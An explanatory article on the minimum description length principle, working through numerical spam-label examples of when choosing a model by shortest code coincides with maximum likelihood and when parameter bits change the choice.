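# Choosing a model by minimum description length, and when this is the same as maximum likelihood

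## How a probability model becomes a code for labels

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing the statistical explanation that allows the shortest complete description of the data, including the bits that describe the explanation itself. Statisticians use it mostly for model selection, where they decide how complicated a model the data can support, for example, what degree a polynomial should have.

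Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a model's parameters, picks the values that make the observed data most probable. Papers on neural networks often state that the MDL principle "reduces to" maximum likelihood for parametric classes. Whether this is true depends mainly on whether the description length includes the bits needed to describe the parameters. To see why, we first need to know how a probability becomes a number of bits.

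### Learning as compression

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) starts with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other visible pattern. A code designed for that imbalance needs about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,200 bits in total. Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, so Grünwald equates learning about data with compressing it.

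The oldest and simplest version of the principle has two parts. Among the candidate hypotheses H for data D, choose the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number of bits that describe the data with the hypothesis's help. Grünwald's standard case is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to state, but it may leave large errors, and the description has to list them. A polynomial of degree n−1 goes exactly through any n points (with distinct inputs) and leaves no errors, but now there are n coefficients to write down. The sum is usually smallest somewhere in between. The L(H) term belongs to the definition. Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, asks for the shortest description "when the complexity of the model itself is also accounted for".

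The idea goes back to the 1960s. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave sequences of symbols prior probabilities according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print them. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, a translation of a 1965 paper, defined the complexity of an object y given another object x as the length of the shortest program that obtains y from x. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so it serves as an ideal. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) still uses it this way, as a lower bound (up to a constant) on the length of practical codes for labels given inputs. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, developed a usable version for sorting things into classes, according to Grünwald without knowing of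 Kolmogorov's notion. They proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the briefest record of all the measurements, including a description of the classes, since the reader does not know them beforehand. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, used description length to choose both the number of parameters in a time-series model and their values. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, credit that paper with the name MDL and with the two-part code for parametric models.

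### From codewords to probabilities

A code assigns a string of binary digits, called a codeword, to each item that might be sent. To send codewords one after another without separators, the sender needs a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The table shows a prefix code for three labels next to a code that is not a prefix code.

| Label | Probability | Prefix code | Length in bits | 2^(−length) | Ambiguous code |
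|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 10 |
| c | 1/4 | 11 | 2 | 1/4 | 01 |

In the prefix code a = 0, b = 10, c = 11, the string 01011 can only mean a, b, c. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, the code would be ambiguous, because 010 could mean a then b, or c then a.

A prefix code can have only a few short codewords. Once 0 stands for a, for example, no other codeword may start with 0, which rules out half of all binary strings. In general, a codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of the strings. Different codewords use up different strings, so these fractions sum to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies it, some prefix code has those lengths. The lengths 1, 2 and 2 in the table give a sum of exactly 1. Lengths of 1, 1 and 2 would give 1.25, so no prefix code has them.

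For any probability distribution p, we can give each outcome a codeword of −log₂ p bits. Then 2^(−length) equals p, and the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality because probabilities sum to 1. Conversely, 2^(−length) in any prefix code can be read as a probability. If these values sum to less than 1, the remainder goes to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. So a code and a probability distribution are two ways of writing the same thing, with shorter codewords for more probable outcomes. Grünwald calls this the most important observation of his tutorial.

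A codeword must have a whole number of bits, but −log₂ p is rarely a whole number, so the sender has to round it up. If the sender encodes the whole sequence of labels with one codeword, rounding adds at most one bit for the entire dataset, and MDL authors ignore it. If the data come from p, no code has a smaller expected length than the one with lengths −log₂ p. The sender can use this code without believing that the data come from p, and the resulting length is well defined either way.

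### Why most label sequences stay long

Suppose there are sixteen e-mails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam". Eight contain a link, and seven of those are spam. Of the eight without a link, one is spam.

Writing the labels as plain binary digits takes one bit per label, 16 bits in all. More generally, a uniform code takes n log₂ K bits for n labels in K classes. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this code as the baseline that any learned model has to beat. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the baseline is about 199,000 bits.

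Now suppose the hypothesis is that an e-mail is spam with probability 7/8 if it has a link and 1/8 if it does not. Fourteen of the sixteen labels are the ones this hypothesis makes likely, and each takes −log₂(7/8) = 0.193 bits. The other two take −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits each, so the total is 2.70 + 6 = 8.70 bits. Encoding one label at a time would take at least 16 binary digits, because every codeword has at least one digit. A single codeword for all sixteen labels takes 9.

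Sixteen binary labels can form 65,536 patterns, and the code for this hypothesis shortens only the 2,517 with four surprises or fewer, about one in 26. Every other pattern takes more than 16 bits, and the worst takes 48. Every code has a limit of this kind, because the Kraft inequality lets a code save k bits or more on at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all patterns. Grünwald calculates that the chance of compressing fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. Blier and Ollivier prove a version for classification. If the labels are uniformly random, then with high probability no code is more than a few bits shorter than n log₂ K, even if it uses the inputs.

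A short code length is evidence of real structure in the labels only if the code was fixed before anyone saw the labels. Grünwald points out that after seeing a sequence, one can always design a code that represents it by the single digit 1, even if the sequence has no structure. Much of the trouble with equating MDL and maximum likelihood comes from this condition, because maximum likelihood uses the labels to choose the hypothesis.

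### The sender, the receiver and the inputs

In supervised learning there are inputs (e-mails, images) and labels to predict from them. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, turned this into a communication problem. A sender sees the inputs and the correct outputs. A receiver sees only the inputs. The two agree on a network architecture beforehand; the sender then fits the network to all the training cases, transmits its weights, and transmits for each case the discrepancy between the network's output and the correct one. The receiver runs the network, adds the discrepancies and recovers every output exactly. Blier and Ollivier use the same arrangement and call the two parties Alice and Bob, as do Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*

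It may look like cheating to hand the receiver the inputs for free. The sixteen e-mails could easily take up a million bits, against 16 for their labels. But the task is to learn how labels depend on inputs, and a hypothesis of this kind makes no statement about which inputs turn up. If the sender did have to transmit the e-mails, the bill would grow by the same million bits under every hypothesis, and the ranking would stay as it was. Yang and colleagues give essentially this reason for leaving the inputs out of the code length: the goal is the distribution of labels given inputs, not the joint distribution of both. (For a model that also tries to describe the inputs, the argument fails.)

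The usual loss for training a classifier, cross-entropy, is the average over the training cases of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In the e-mail example it is 0.377. Multiplying this by the 16 cases and dividing by ln 2 to convert to bits gives the same code length as before, 8.70 bits. For regression, Hinton and van Camp show that if both parties encode the errors with a Gaussian distribution of fixed width, minimising the code length means minimising the squared error.

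Blier and Ollivier write that minimising the description length of the labels over the parameters of a model class is equivalent to minimising the ordinary classification loss. They call it an obvious limitation that Alice and Bob must both know the model in advance. In the e-mail example, a receiver who has the sixteen e-mails and the 9-digit message but not the numbers 7/8 and 1/8 cannot decode the labels. The receiver cannot work those numbers out either, because they come from the labels. Cross-entropy loss is therefore the code length of the labels for a receiver who already has the fitted model, which is only the L(D|H) term of the two-part formula. Any other receiver also needs the parameters, or some scheme that makes up for not having them.

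### Hypotheses, model classes and maximum likelihood

A hypothesis is one fully specified probability distribution for labels given inputs, such as a network with all its weights set. A model class is a family of hypotheses of the same form, indexed by parameters, such as one architecture with all its possible weights. Blier and Ollivier use "model" for the single distribution, while Grünwald and Yang et al. use it for the family, so "the code length of a model" can mean two things.

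In the e-mail example, the natural model class has two parameters, the probability of spam given a link and the probability of spam without one. Here are five of its hypotheses and the code length of the observed labels under each.

| P(spam), link / no link | 14 expected labels | 2 surprises | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 14.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 5.81 | 4.00 | 9.81 |
| 7/8, 1/8 | 2.70 | 6.00 | 8.70 |
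| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.20 | 13.29 | 13.49 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

An overconfident model needs long codewords for the labels it gets wrong. The model in the bottom row assigns probability 1 to spam whenever a message has a link, so if such a message is not spam, its label has probability zero and therefore no codeword.

Maximum likelihood selects the hypothesis in the class under which the observed labels are most probable. For the e-mails with a link, this means choosing the a that maximises a⁷(1−a), or equivalently 7 log a + log(1−a). Setting the derivative to zero gives 7/a = 1/(1−a), so a = 7/8, the observed frequency. The same calculation gives 1/8 for the e-mails without a link. The code length −log₂ p falls as p rises, so the maximum likelihood hypothesis is always the one in the class with the shortest code for the labels. This part of the claim that minimum description length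 reduces to maximum likelihood is true by definition.

A single hypothesis determines a code, but, as Yang and colleagues stress, a model class, which is a family of hypotheses, does not. The Kraft inequality shows this. Suppose each label pattern had the code length it gets under its own best hypothesis. The pattern where every e-mail with a link is spam and no other is would then have length 0, under the hypothesis in the bottom row. The reverse pattern, all spam, and no spam would also have length 0. These four patterns already contribute 4 to a sum that must not exceed 1. So no code can match the best fit on every pattern. A universal code comes close on all of them, but it has to use extra bits.

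In 1968, Wallace and Boulton noticed that minimising only the part of their message that records the things themselves, leaving out the description of the classes, amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the classes' proportions and properties. But they could not use this to find the number of classes, because that part of the message only gets shorter as classes are added.

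## Deciding whether maximum likelihood is already the shortest code

Maximum likelihood training minimises only one term of the two-part formula, the bits for the labels. It also finds the minimum description length hypothesis if the other term, the bits for the parameters, doesn't change which hypothesis has the shortest total code. That depends on which hypotheses are being compared and how the sender encodes them. You can usually determine both before training.

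### What the claim rests on

Classifiers can be far too confident on inputs unlike their training data, and Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024) use description lengths to correct this in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*. In their background section, they describe MDL as choosing the hypothesis whose code describes the training labels, given the inputs, in the fewest bits. They write that for parametric classes such as neural networks, "the MDL principle reduces to the maximum likelihood principle", so the learner minimises the usual training loss. In support, they cite Grünwald's tutorial and *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020).

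Dwivedi and colleagues state that MDL reduces to maximum likelihood, but only for a single parametric family. They add that the advantage of MDL comes from more complicated sets of codes, such as a nested union of families (the polynomials of degree one, which lie inside those of degree two, and so on). They repeat both points in an appendix, where they write that maximum likelihood breaks down with nested families.

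Grünwald's tutorial is an odder source for the claim, since it presents MDL largely as a remedy for what maximum likelihood does wrong. He is worried about overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of the training data and then predicts new data badly. He writes that maximum likelihood "must be modified and extended with additional, typically ad hoc principles" before it can safely choose a model's structure, such as its number of parameters, and that MDL protects against overfitting automatically. The preface to his textbook, *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007), repeats this almost word for word.

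The claim is limited to parametric models, which Grünwald defines as families whose distributions vary smoothly with a fixed number of parameters. A single network architecture fits this definition, at least roughly, but the set of neural networks of all sizes does not. Ng and colleagues keep one network throughout, so the claim is right for their purpose, though it would be wrong as advice on choosing between a small network and a large one. They also go beyond maximum likelihood when they judge a new input. They imagine refitting the network once for each possible label, and they lower the confidence of a prediction if the network could have fitted the other labels just as easily.

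### An example with twenty labels

Suppose there are twenty new e-mails. Ten have no link, and two of these are spam. The other ten have a link, and eight of these are spam. Each e-mail is labeled 1 if it is spam and 0 if it is not, so sending the labels uncompressed takes 20 bits.

The model class is the same as before, and maximum likelihood again sets its two parameters to the observed frequencies, 0.2 without a link and 0.8 with one. Sixteen labels then have probability 0.8 and take 0.32 bits each, and the other four have probability 0.2 and take 2.32 bits each, for a total of 14.44 bits.

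The receiver needs the two probabilities as well. Suppose both parties agreed beforehand to write each of them with 8 bits, as one of the 256 fractions 0/255, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 255/255. This grid happens to contain 0.2 (51/255) and 0.8 (204/255), so the sender loses nothing by rounding. The message now takes 16 + 14.44 = 30.44 bits. (Eight bits is more precision than ten labels can justify, and a coarser grid would shorten the message.)

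The grid has 65,536 settings of the two parameters, and each takes 16 bits to state. The setting with the shortest total message is therefore the one with the fewest label bits, so within this class MDL and maximum likelihood both choose (0.2, 0.8). But the total message with that setting is 30.44 bits, and sending the labels raw would take only 20, so the sender would do better without the class.

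Here is the same calculation for four model classes, with 8 bits for every parameter.

| Model class | Parameters | Label bits at the best fit | Parameter bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam has probability 1/2 for every e-mail | 0 | 20.00 | 0 | 20.00 |
| One probability for all e-mails | 1 | 20.00 | 8 | 28.00 |
| One probability for each input (link, no link) | 2 | 14.44 | 16 | 30.44 |
| A separate probability for each e-mail | 20 | 0 | 160 | 160.00 |

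Someone who compares the classes by maximum likelihood looks only at the third column and picks the last row, where every e-mail has its own parameter and the model has memorised the labels. Ranking the classes by total length gives the reverse order. A parameter that will only ever be 0 or 1 needs 1 bit rather than 8, and with that shorter code the twenty parameters take 20 bits and the labels none. This is the same total as sending the labels raw, because the sender has only moved them from the second part of the message to the first.

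The pattern in the third column holds in general. Grünwald and Roos point out that choosing between nested classes by best fit will select the largest one except on very special data.

### When the parameter bits make no difference

Encoding the labels under the setting θ takes N(θ) = −log₂ p(labels | inputs, θ) bits. Maximum likelihood minimises N(θ), while two-part MDL minimises L(θ) + N(θ), where L(θ) is the number of bits needed to encode θ.

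Let h be the maximum likelihood setting and m the MDL setting. Since m has the smallest total,

L(m) + N(m) ≤ L(h) + N(h), and so N(m) − N(h) ≤ L(h) − L(m).

The left side of the second inequality is the number of extra bits the labels take when MDL chooses m over h. The right side is the number of bits saved on stating the parameters. So MDL chooses a setting with a worse fit only if stating that setting saves at least as many bits as the worse fit adds. If L is the same for every θ, the right side is zero, and m must fit the labels as well as h does. If L varies by only a few bits while the labels take thousands, m fits almost as well as h.

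People end up with maximum likelihood by leaving L out, by giving every setting a codeword of the same length, by adding one fixed code length for the whole class, or by collecting so much data that the differences in L become negligible. These are not equally good reasons for using maximum likelihood.

Both definitions quoted above in effect leave out L. Dwivedi and colleagues state the basic principle as choosing, from a set of distributions, the one that minimises log(1/Q(y)) for the observed labels y. That expression counts only label bits, so within a single parametric family, minimising it gives the maximum likelihood setting. Ng and colleagues also leave out L in their background section, although in their introduction they describe MDL as minimising the combined code length of the model and the data.

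The sender can leave out L if the receiver already has the hypothesis. If both parties instead have the same four spam filters, the sender needs 2 more bits to name the one to use, or log₂ M more bits for M filters. But a class with continuous parameters contains infinitely many hypotheses, and no fixed number of bits is enough to name an arbitrary one. The sender then needs a finite list or a different kind of code to write a message the receiver can decode.

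### Codewords of equal length

A network stored on a computer comes from a finite list, because each weight has a fixed number of bits. *Entropy-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Wiedemann, Marban and colleagues, 2018) fixes the network's architecture and lets each of its n weights take one of K values. With K large enough, this covers every network of that architecture that a digital device can represent. If all K values are equally probable in advance, each weight takes log₂ K bits and every network takes n log₂ K bits. With K = 2³², this is 32n bits, the network's size in ordinary single-precision storage.

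With a uniform code, the weights take the same number of bits to describe in every network, so the two-part objective becomes the standard maximum likelihood objective. Wiedemann and colleagues mention this as a drawback, because they want to make networks smaller and a constant term does not help with that. They replace the uniform code with one that gives shorter codewords to the weight values that occur most often in the network. Mostly zero weights then take fewer bits to describe than evenly spread weights, and the best network under the new objective is generally no longer the maximum likelihood one.

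This is probably the most useful reading of the claim for neural networks. If the architecture is fixed and the sender stores the weights in the usual 32-bit format, every setting of the weights takes the same number of bits, so the setting with the lowest training loss gives the shortest message. That message may still be very long. A million weights take 32 million bits in this format, while the raw MNIST labels take about 199,000. The bits for the weights therefore matter when comparing the network with the uniform code or with a network half its size.

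Dwivedi and colleagues describe the maximum likelihood estimate as "the continuum limit of two-part MDL", meaning that the two-part estimate approaches it as the grid of allowed parameter values gets finer. They refer readers to Grünwald's textbook, which has one section on two-part codes and maximum likelihood and a later one on parameter estimation. Every point on a given grid has a codeword of the same length, so the two-part code selects the point that fits best. Suppose one e-mail in three is spam, so that the maximum likelihood estimate is 1/3. The code selects 0.3 on a grid with steps of 0.1, 0.33 with steps of 0.01, and 0.333 with steps of 0.001, and these values converge to 1/3.

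The code length does not converge, however. In the example with twenty labels, a 32-bit grid selects (0.2, 0.8), as the 8-bit grid did, but the message grows from 30.44 bits to 78.44. Its length increases without limit as the grid gets finer. So the maximum likelihood estimate is the limit of the hypotheses that two-part codes select, but if the estimate can be any real number, no two-part code can state it in a finite number of bits.

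### One fixed cost for the whole class

A code can avoid the grid altogether if the sender never states the parameters. This is what normalized maximum likelihood (NML) does, the universal code with the smallest worst-case regret. For labels y, its length is

−log₂ p(y | θ̂(y)) + log₂ Σ p(y′ | θ̂(y′))

where θ̂(y) is the maximum likelihood setting for the labels y, and the sum runs over every label pattern y′ that could have occurred. For the twenty e-mails there are 1,048,576 such patterns. The first term is the familiar 14.44 bits. The second is the parametric complexity, and since it already includes all patterns, it is the same number whichever labels actually arrived.

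Grünwald and Roos use this to define what an MDL estimate of the parameters is. They attach a non-negative weight v(θ) to each setting, which they call a luckiness function, and choose the θ that minimises

−log p(labels | θ) − log v(θ).

The normalising term does not affect the choice. The result is the maximum likelihood estimate if v is constant, and a version of it penalised by −log v(θ) if v varies. Some MDL researchers suspected in the early literature that two-part codes on a discrete grid would give better estimates than this. Grünwald and Roos report that no conceptual or mathematical support for this has emerged in some thirty years, and that the general estimators also have a code length interpretation.

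This is a better argument for the equivalence than the continuum limit because it uses an actual code of finite length. It requires the sum to be finite, which is always true for class labels, since n labels in K classes have only Kⁿ patterns and none has a probability above 1. With real-valued labels the sum becomes an integral, and Grünwald and Roos note that with constant v it diverges for almost every standard model with unbounded outcomes, even a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean. Dwivedi and colleagues give the example of linear regression with more parameters than data points. If the inputs are in general position, the model can fit any outputs exactly, so the maximised likelihood is the same constant for all outputs and its integral is infinite. One can still compute a maximum likelihood fit, but it no longer corresponds to a code of this kind.

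The code can save nothing even when the sum is finite. If, for each of the Kⁿ patterns, the class has a setting that gives it probability 1, then every term in the sum is 1 and the complexity is n log₂ K bits. The NML length then equals the uniform code's for any labels. The equivalence still holds exactly, because maximum likelihood picks the setting that appears in the first term of the NML length.

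### More data under a fixed charge

Now suppose the code for the parameters gives some settings shorter codewords than others. For each probability, the sender first writes one bit to say whether the value is 1/2. If it is not, eight more bits give a point on the grid from before. So 1/2 takes 1 bit, and every grid value takes 9. (The lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality with equality: 1/2 + 256/512 = 1.) The table shows the total message length for two hypotheses as the number of e-mails grows and the proportions of spam stay the same.

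| E-mails | Total with (1/2, 1/2) | Total with (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.00 | 32.44 |
| 60 | 62.00 | 61.32 |
| 200 | 202.00 | 162.39 |
| 2,000 | 2,002.00 | 1,461.86 |

With 20 e-mails, MDL selects the hypothesis that ignores the links, while maximum likelihood selects a different one. At 60 e-mails, MDL has just switched to the maximum likelihood choice. That choice takes 16 more bits to state, however many e-mails there are, but it encodes each e-mail in 0.28 fewer bits on average.

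Dividing both sides of the inequality above by the number of cases n shows that the MDL setting fits worse than the maximum likelihood setting by at most (L(h) − L(m))/n bits per label. With a fixed finite list of settings, this bound goes to zero as n grows. Grünwald gives a related result for a finite list of hypotheses when one of them generated the data independently. With probability 1, MDL then selects the true hypothesis for all large enough samples, whatever finite code lengths the hypotheses have. For a smooth class with few parameters relative to n, Grünwald and Roos say that practical luckiness functions usually give an MDL estimate almost indistinguishable from the maximum likelihood estimate.

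All these results need the number of parameters to stay fixed, or at least small, while the data grow. Neural networks usually don't meet this condition. Suppose a network has as many weights as training cases, and the codewords for two of its settings differ by a few bits per weight. Then the difference L(h) − L(m) is a few bits per label. But a label in one of ten classes takes only 3.32 bits without a model, so the inequality allows MDL to choose a setting that fits very badly. With a hundred weights per case, as in many image classifiers, the limit is even higher, too high to show how close the two choices are.

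A shorter code for the weights does not justify ignoring the parameter bits. Dwivedi and colleagues quote the standard formula for the parametric complexity of a regular class with d parameters, roughly (d/2) log n, which holds for fixed d as n goes to infinity. For a network with 60,000 weights and the 60,000 MNIST images, the formula gives about 476,000 bits, more than twice the length of the raw labels. The formula is outside its range there, so this number should not be taken as the network's actual complexity, but it does show that we cannot treat the parameter bits as a small correction that more data will soon make irrelevant. More data would help if the network stayed the same size, but practitioners tend to use a larger network when they have more data.

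### How an equal charge can lead to overfitting

Grünwald gives an example in which MDL and maximum likelihood coincide at every sample size and both always overfit. It uses Markov chains, which model sequences of symbols. In a chain of order k, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the previous k symbols. Binary sequences have 2ᵏ possible contexts of k symbols, so the chain has 2ᵏ parameters, plus a starting state that gives the first k symbols.

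Among chains of all orders, the one that best fits a sequence of length n typically has order n − 1. For the sequence 011, a chain of order 2 can start in the state 01 and give probability 1 to a 1 after 01, so the whole sequence has probability 1. The chain describes nothing beyond the sequence itself, and its parameters for the three other contexts are arbitrary.

A sensible two-part code avoids this. In the tutorial's first attempt, the sender states the order k and then, for each of the 2ᵏ contexts, a count between 0 and n, using log₂(n+1) bits per count. All chains of the same order take the same number of bits to describe, so the maximum likelihood chain gives the shortest total code within each order. The description length rises steeply with the order. For 20 symbols, each parameter takes 4.39 bits, so the eight parameters of an order-3 chain take 35 bits before the sender encodes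 any symbols.

The sender could instead use a different code for each n, one that is uniform over the chains of order n − 1 whose parameters are all 0 or 1. There are finitely many of these chains, so they can all have codewords of equal length, and no other chain has a codeword. The chain with the shortest total message is then the one on the list that fits best, and for every sequence of length n some chain on the list fits perfectly. MDL therefore coincides with maximum likelihood, and it overfits however large n becomes, because the list changes with n and always includes a chain that can memorise the sequence.

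For a sequence of 20 binary symbols, a chain of order 19 has 524,288 parameters and needs 19 digits for its starting state. At one bit per parameter, its codeword has 524,307 bits, while the raw sequence has only 20. Comparing the chains only with one another would miss this problem. If every candidate model takes the same number of bits to describe, MDL and maximum likelihood are guaranteed to agree, but the model they choose may not capture any regularity in the data.

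Grünwald rules the example out by requiring that the code for hypotheses not change with the sample size. The count code departs slightly from this rule because its grid gets finer as n grows, but the codelength it assigns to a chain of a given order grows only with the logarithm of n. With one code for all sample sizes, the two-part method is consistent for many kinds of model, including Markov chains. If a chain with a finite codeword generated the data, then with probability 1 there is a sample size beyond which MDL always selects it. This is roughly because there are vastly more chains of high order than of low order. By the Kraft inequality, nearly all high-order chains must have long codewords, and they cannot save enough bits on a sequence of moderate length to make up for this.

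The consistency guarantee takes effect only at a sample size that depends on the true chain and on the code, and this size may be far larger than any sample one will ever have. Grünwald says that consistency does not justify arbitrary codes, since different codes select different hypotheses on small samples.

Similarly, suppose a deep learning engineer moves to a wider network whenever the training set grows, and always uses 32 bits to encode each weight. At each stage, every setting of the weights takes the same number of bits, but the code changes from one stage to the next. If each network is large enough to fit its training labels perfectly, the weights with the lowest training loss will give the shortest message every time. This is not evidence that the networks will predict well, though they may do so for other reasons.

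### Trained networks are often not maximum likelihood fits

So far, we could compute the maximum likelihood setting directly. For networks we often can't, and the training procedure may be designed to stay away from that setting.

Weight decay is the most common example. It adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss, which keeps the weights small. In the example with twenty e-mails, we can write each probability as 1/(1 + e^(−w)), as a small network would, and add w²/2 for each of the two weights to the total loss in natural logarithms. The best setting then moves from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.29, 0.71), and the labels take 15.05 bits, 0.61 more than before.

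The penalty corresponds to encoding w with a bell curve centred on zero, so a weight near zero takes fewer bits than a large one. Leaving aside a constant that is the same for all settings, each of the two weights takes 1.39 bits at the maximum likelihood setting and 0.58 at the new one. So the new setting saves 1.61 bits on the weights and uses 0.61 more on the labels. This is an MDL estimate in the sense of Grünwald and Roos, with a luckiness function that is not constant. They give the same interpretation of the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and tends to set many of them to zero. Someone who trains with weight decay can therefore still claim to be following the MDL principle, but not that it has reduced to maximum likelihood.

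With ten times as many e-mails in the same proportions, the penalised setting is about (0.21, 0.79), close to the observed frequencies, because there are few parameters and many cases. When a network has more weights than cases, the penalised solution is not guaranteed to be close to the maximum likelihood one, and the penalty may greatly influence which solution training finds.

Early stopping has a similar effect. The engineer ends training when the error on validation data stops improving, which may be long before the training loss reaches its minimum. For example, if training starts at (1/2, 1/2) and ends at (0.3, 0.7), the labels take 15.18 bits. Early stopping does not minimise an explicit penalty, so it is harder to say which code the result belongs to.

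A large network may have no maximum likelihood setting of its weights. A network that turns its outputs into probabilities with the formula above, or with its version for several classes, never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. If it can classify all its training cases correctly, making the weights larger can usually keep lowering the loss indefinitely. Ng and colleagues face a similar problem when they refit a network with one extra case, because an overparameterised network can reach an arbitrarily low loss on that case whatever its label. They also allow for the possibility that the original network never finished training, and they refit it to stay close to its earlier predictions on the training cases rather than to the true labels. So even in the paper that makes the claim, the network in use need not be the maximum likelihood fit.

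Finally, an overparameterised class may contain many settings that fit the data equally well. Maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer one of them, and neither does MDL if it adds the same code length for every setting. Dwivedi and colleagues cite evidence that heavily overparameterised models are often not complex once trained, because the architecture, optimisation method, starting point and training data all influence the result. If that is right, much of what makes one trained network better than another does not show up in the likelihood.

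### A short checklist

One can check with three questions whether the lowest training loss also gives the shortest code. If the answer to all three is yes, the maximum likelihood setting, where it exists, is also the MDL choice within the class. The class itself is worth using only if the total length is also less than the n log₂ K bits of the raw labels.

1. Do all the competing hypotheses belong to one model class? If the competition is between architectures, numbers of parameters or sets of input features, the parameter bits differ and have to go into the total.
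2. Does every setting of the parameters cost the same number of bits? With weight decay, a lasso penalty or a code that favours common weight values, it does not. The quantity to minimise is then the label bits plus that charge.
3. Did the sender and receiver fix the code before seeing the labels, and would they keep it for a larger dataset? If they chose the class because it fits these labels, the choice itself needs bits. If they enlarge the class with every increase in the data, they may be repeating the Markov chain example.

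## Charging for parameters with a two-part code

When the competing hypotheses come from classes of different size or form, their parameters take different numbers of bits, and this difference can decide the comparison. Lanterman (2000), in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, a survey of three schools of model selection, splits the message into the class, the parameters and the data. Most authors still call this a two-part code. They leave out the name of the class because, with a fixed list of M classes, it takes log₂ M bits whichever class is chosen.

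1. Name the class. For an endless list, such as polynomials of every degree, the sender needs a code for whole numbers. The simplest one in Grünwald's tutorial spends 2 log₂ j + 1 bits on the number j.
2. Agree on a grid of allowed values for each parameter, and write down one grid point.
3. Encode the labels with the hypothesis at that grid point, which takes −log₂ p bits.
4. Add the lengths. Do this for every class and every grid point, and keep the shortest total.

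MDL uses only the lengths of the codewords, so nobody has to construct them. According to Lanterman, many researchers think MDL is out of their reach because they assume they would have to build the codes, which would take too much computing.

### A coarser grid for the twenty e-mails

With 8 bits for each of its two probabilities, the class that uses links needed 30.44 bits to send the twenty labels, against 20 for sending them raw. Much of that precision was wasted, because each group has ten e-mails and the observed frequency of spam in it can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The sender can choose from these 11 values without ever having to round. This takes log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits per parameter, or 6.92 for both, and brings the message down to 21.36 bits, which is still longer than the raw labels.

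With a grid of only four values, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, each parameter takes 2 bits. The maximum likelihood setting (0.2, 0.8) is no longer available, and the best setting left is (1/8, 7/8). The labels take 15.08 bits, 0.64 more than at the exact fit, but the parameters take only 4. The total is 19.08 bits, which is now less than the raw labels take. Here are the four classes from before, all with this grid.

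| Model class | Parameter bits | Label bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam has probability 1/2 for every e-mail | 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| One probability for all e-mails | 2 | 20.93 | 22.93 |
| One probability for each input (link, no link) | 4 | 15.08 | 19.08 |
| A separate probability for each e-mail | 40 | 3.85 | 43.85 |

Naming one of four classes adds 2 bits to every row. This doesn't change the ranking, but it lengthens the best message from 19.08 to 21.08 bits, which is more than the raw 20.

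All sixteen settings on the grid have codewords of equal length, so MDL picks the one with the highest likelihood. That is not the maximum likelihood setting of the continuous class. Lanterman traces some of the confusion between the two methods to a 1983 paper in which Rissanen wrote that MDL "turns out to degenerate to the more familiar Maximum Likelihood (ML) principle" when the number of parameters is fixed. Later in the paper, Rissanen says only that the best parameter values are in many cases close to the maximum likelihood ones. Lanterman concludes that MDL's reduction to maximum likelihood was always approximate and that applied papers went on treating it as exact. Grünwald also calls it misleading to say that MDL estimation is just maximum likelihood estimation, because the two can differ a lot on small samples.

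A grid with only the values 1/4 and 3/4 would do better on these labels, at 16.64 bits, because 1/4 happens to be close to 0.2. It would do worse if half of each group had been spam (26.15 bits against 24.93 for the four-value grid). The two parties have to agree on the grid before they see the labels, or the sender has to name it in the message. *Unified model selection approach based on minimum description length principle* (2019), which selects Markov chains for studies of whether one time series helps to predict another, includes the grid in the message. The message contains, in order, the number of parameters, the number of bits d per parameter, and the parameters themselves, and the method minimises the total over all three at once. With the whole-number code above, encoding d = 1 takes 1 bit and encoding d = 2 takes 3, so the total would be 17.64 bits for the two-value grid and 22.08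 for the four-value grid.

### Why the best precision is about 1/√n

A finer grid makes the code for the parameters longer and the code for the labels shorter, so some spacing δ minimizes the total length. A parameter between 0 and 1 has about 1/δ possible values and takes log₂(1/δ) bits to encode.

The cost of rounding depends on the shape of the likelihood near its peak. Moving a small distance t away from the maximum likelihood value lengthens the labels by about

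n I t² / (2 ln 2) bits,

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the distribution of a single label responds to the parameter. For a plain probability θ, it is 1/(θ(1−θ)). The nearest grid point is at most δ/2 away, so in the worst case the parameter costs

log₂(1/δ) + n I δ² / (8 ln 2) bits.

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = 2/√(nI). In our example, each parameter has ten labels and θ is 0.2, so I is 6.25 and δ is about 0.253, close to the four-value grid's spacing of 0.25.

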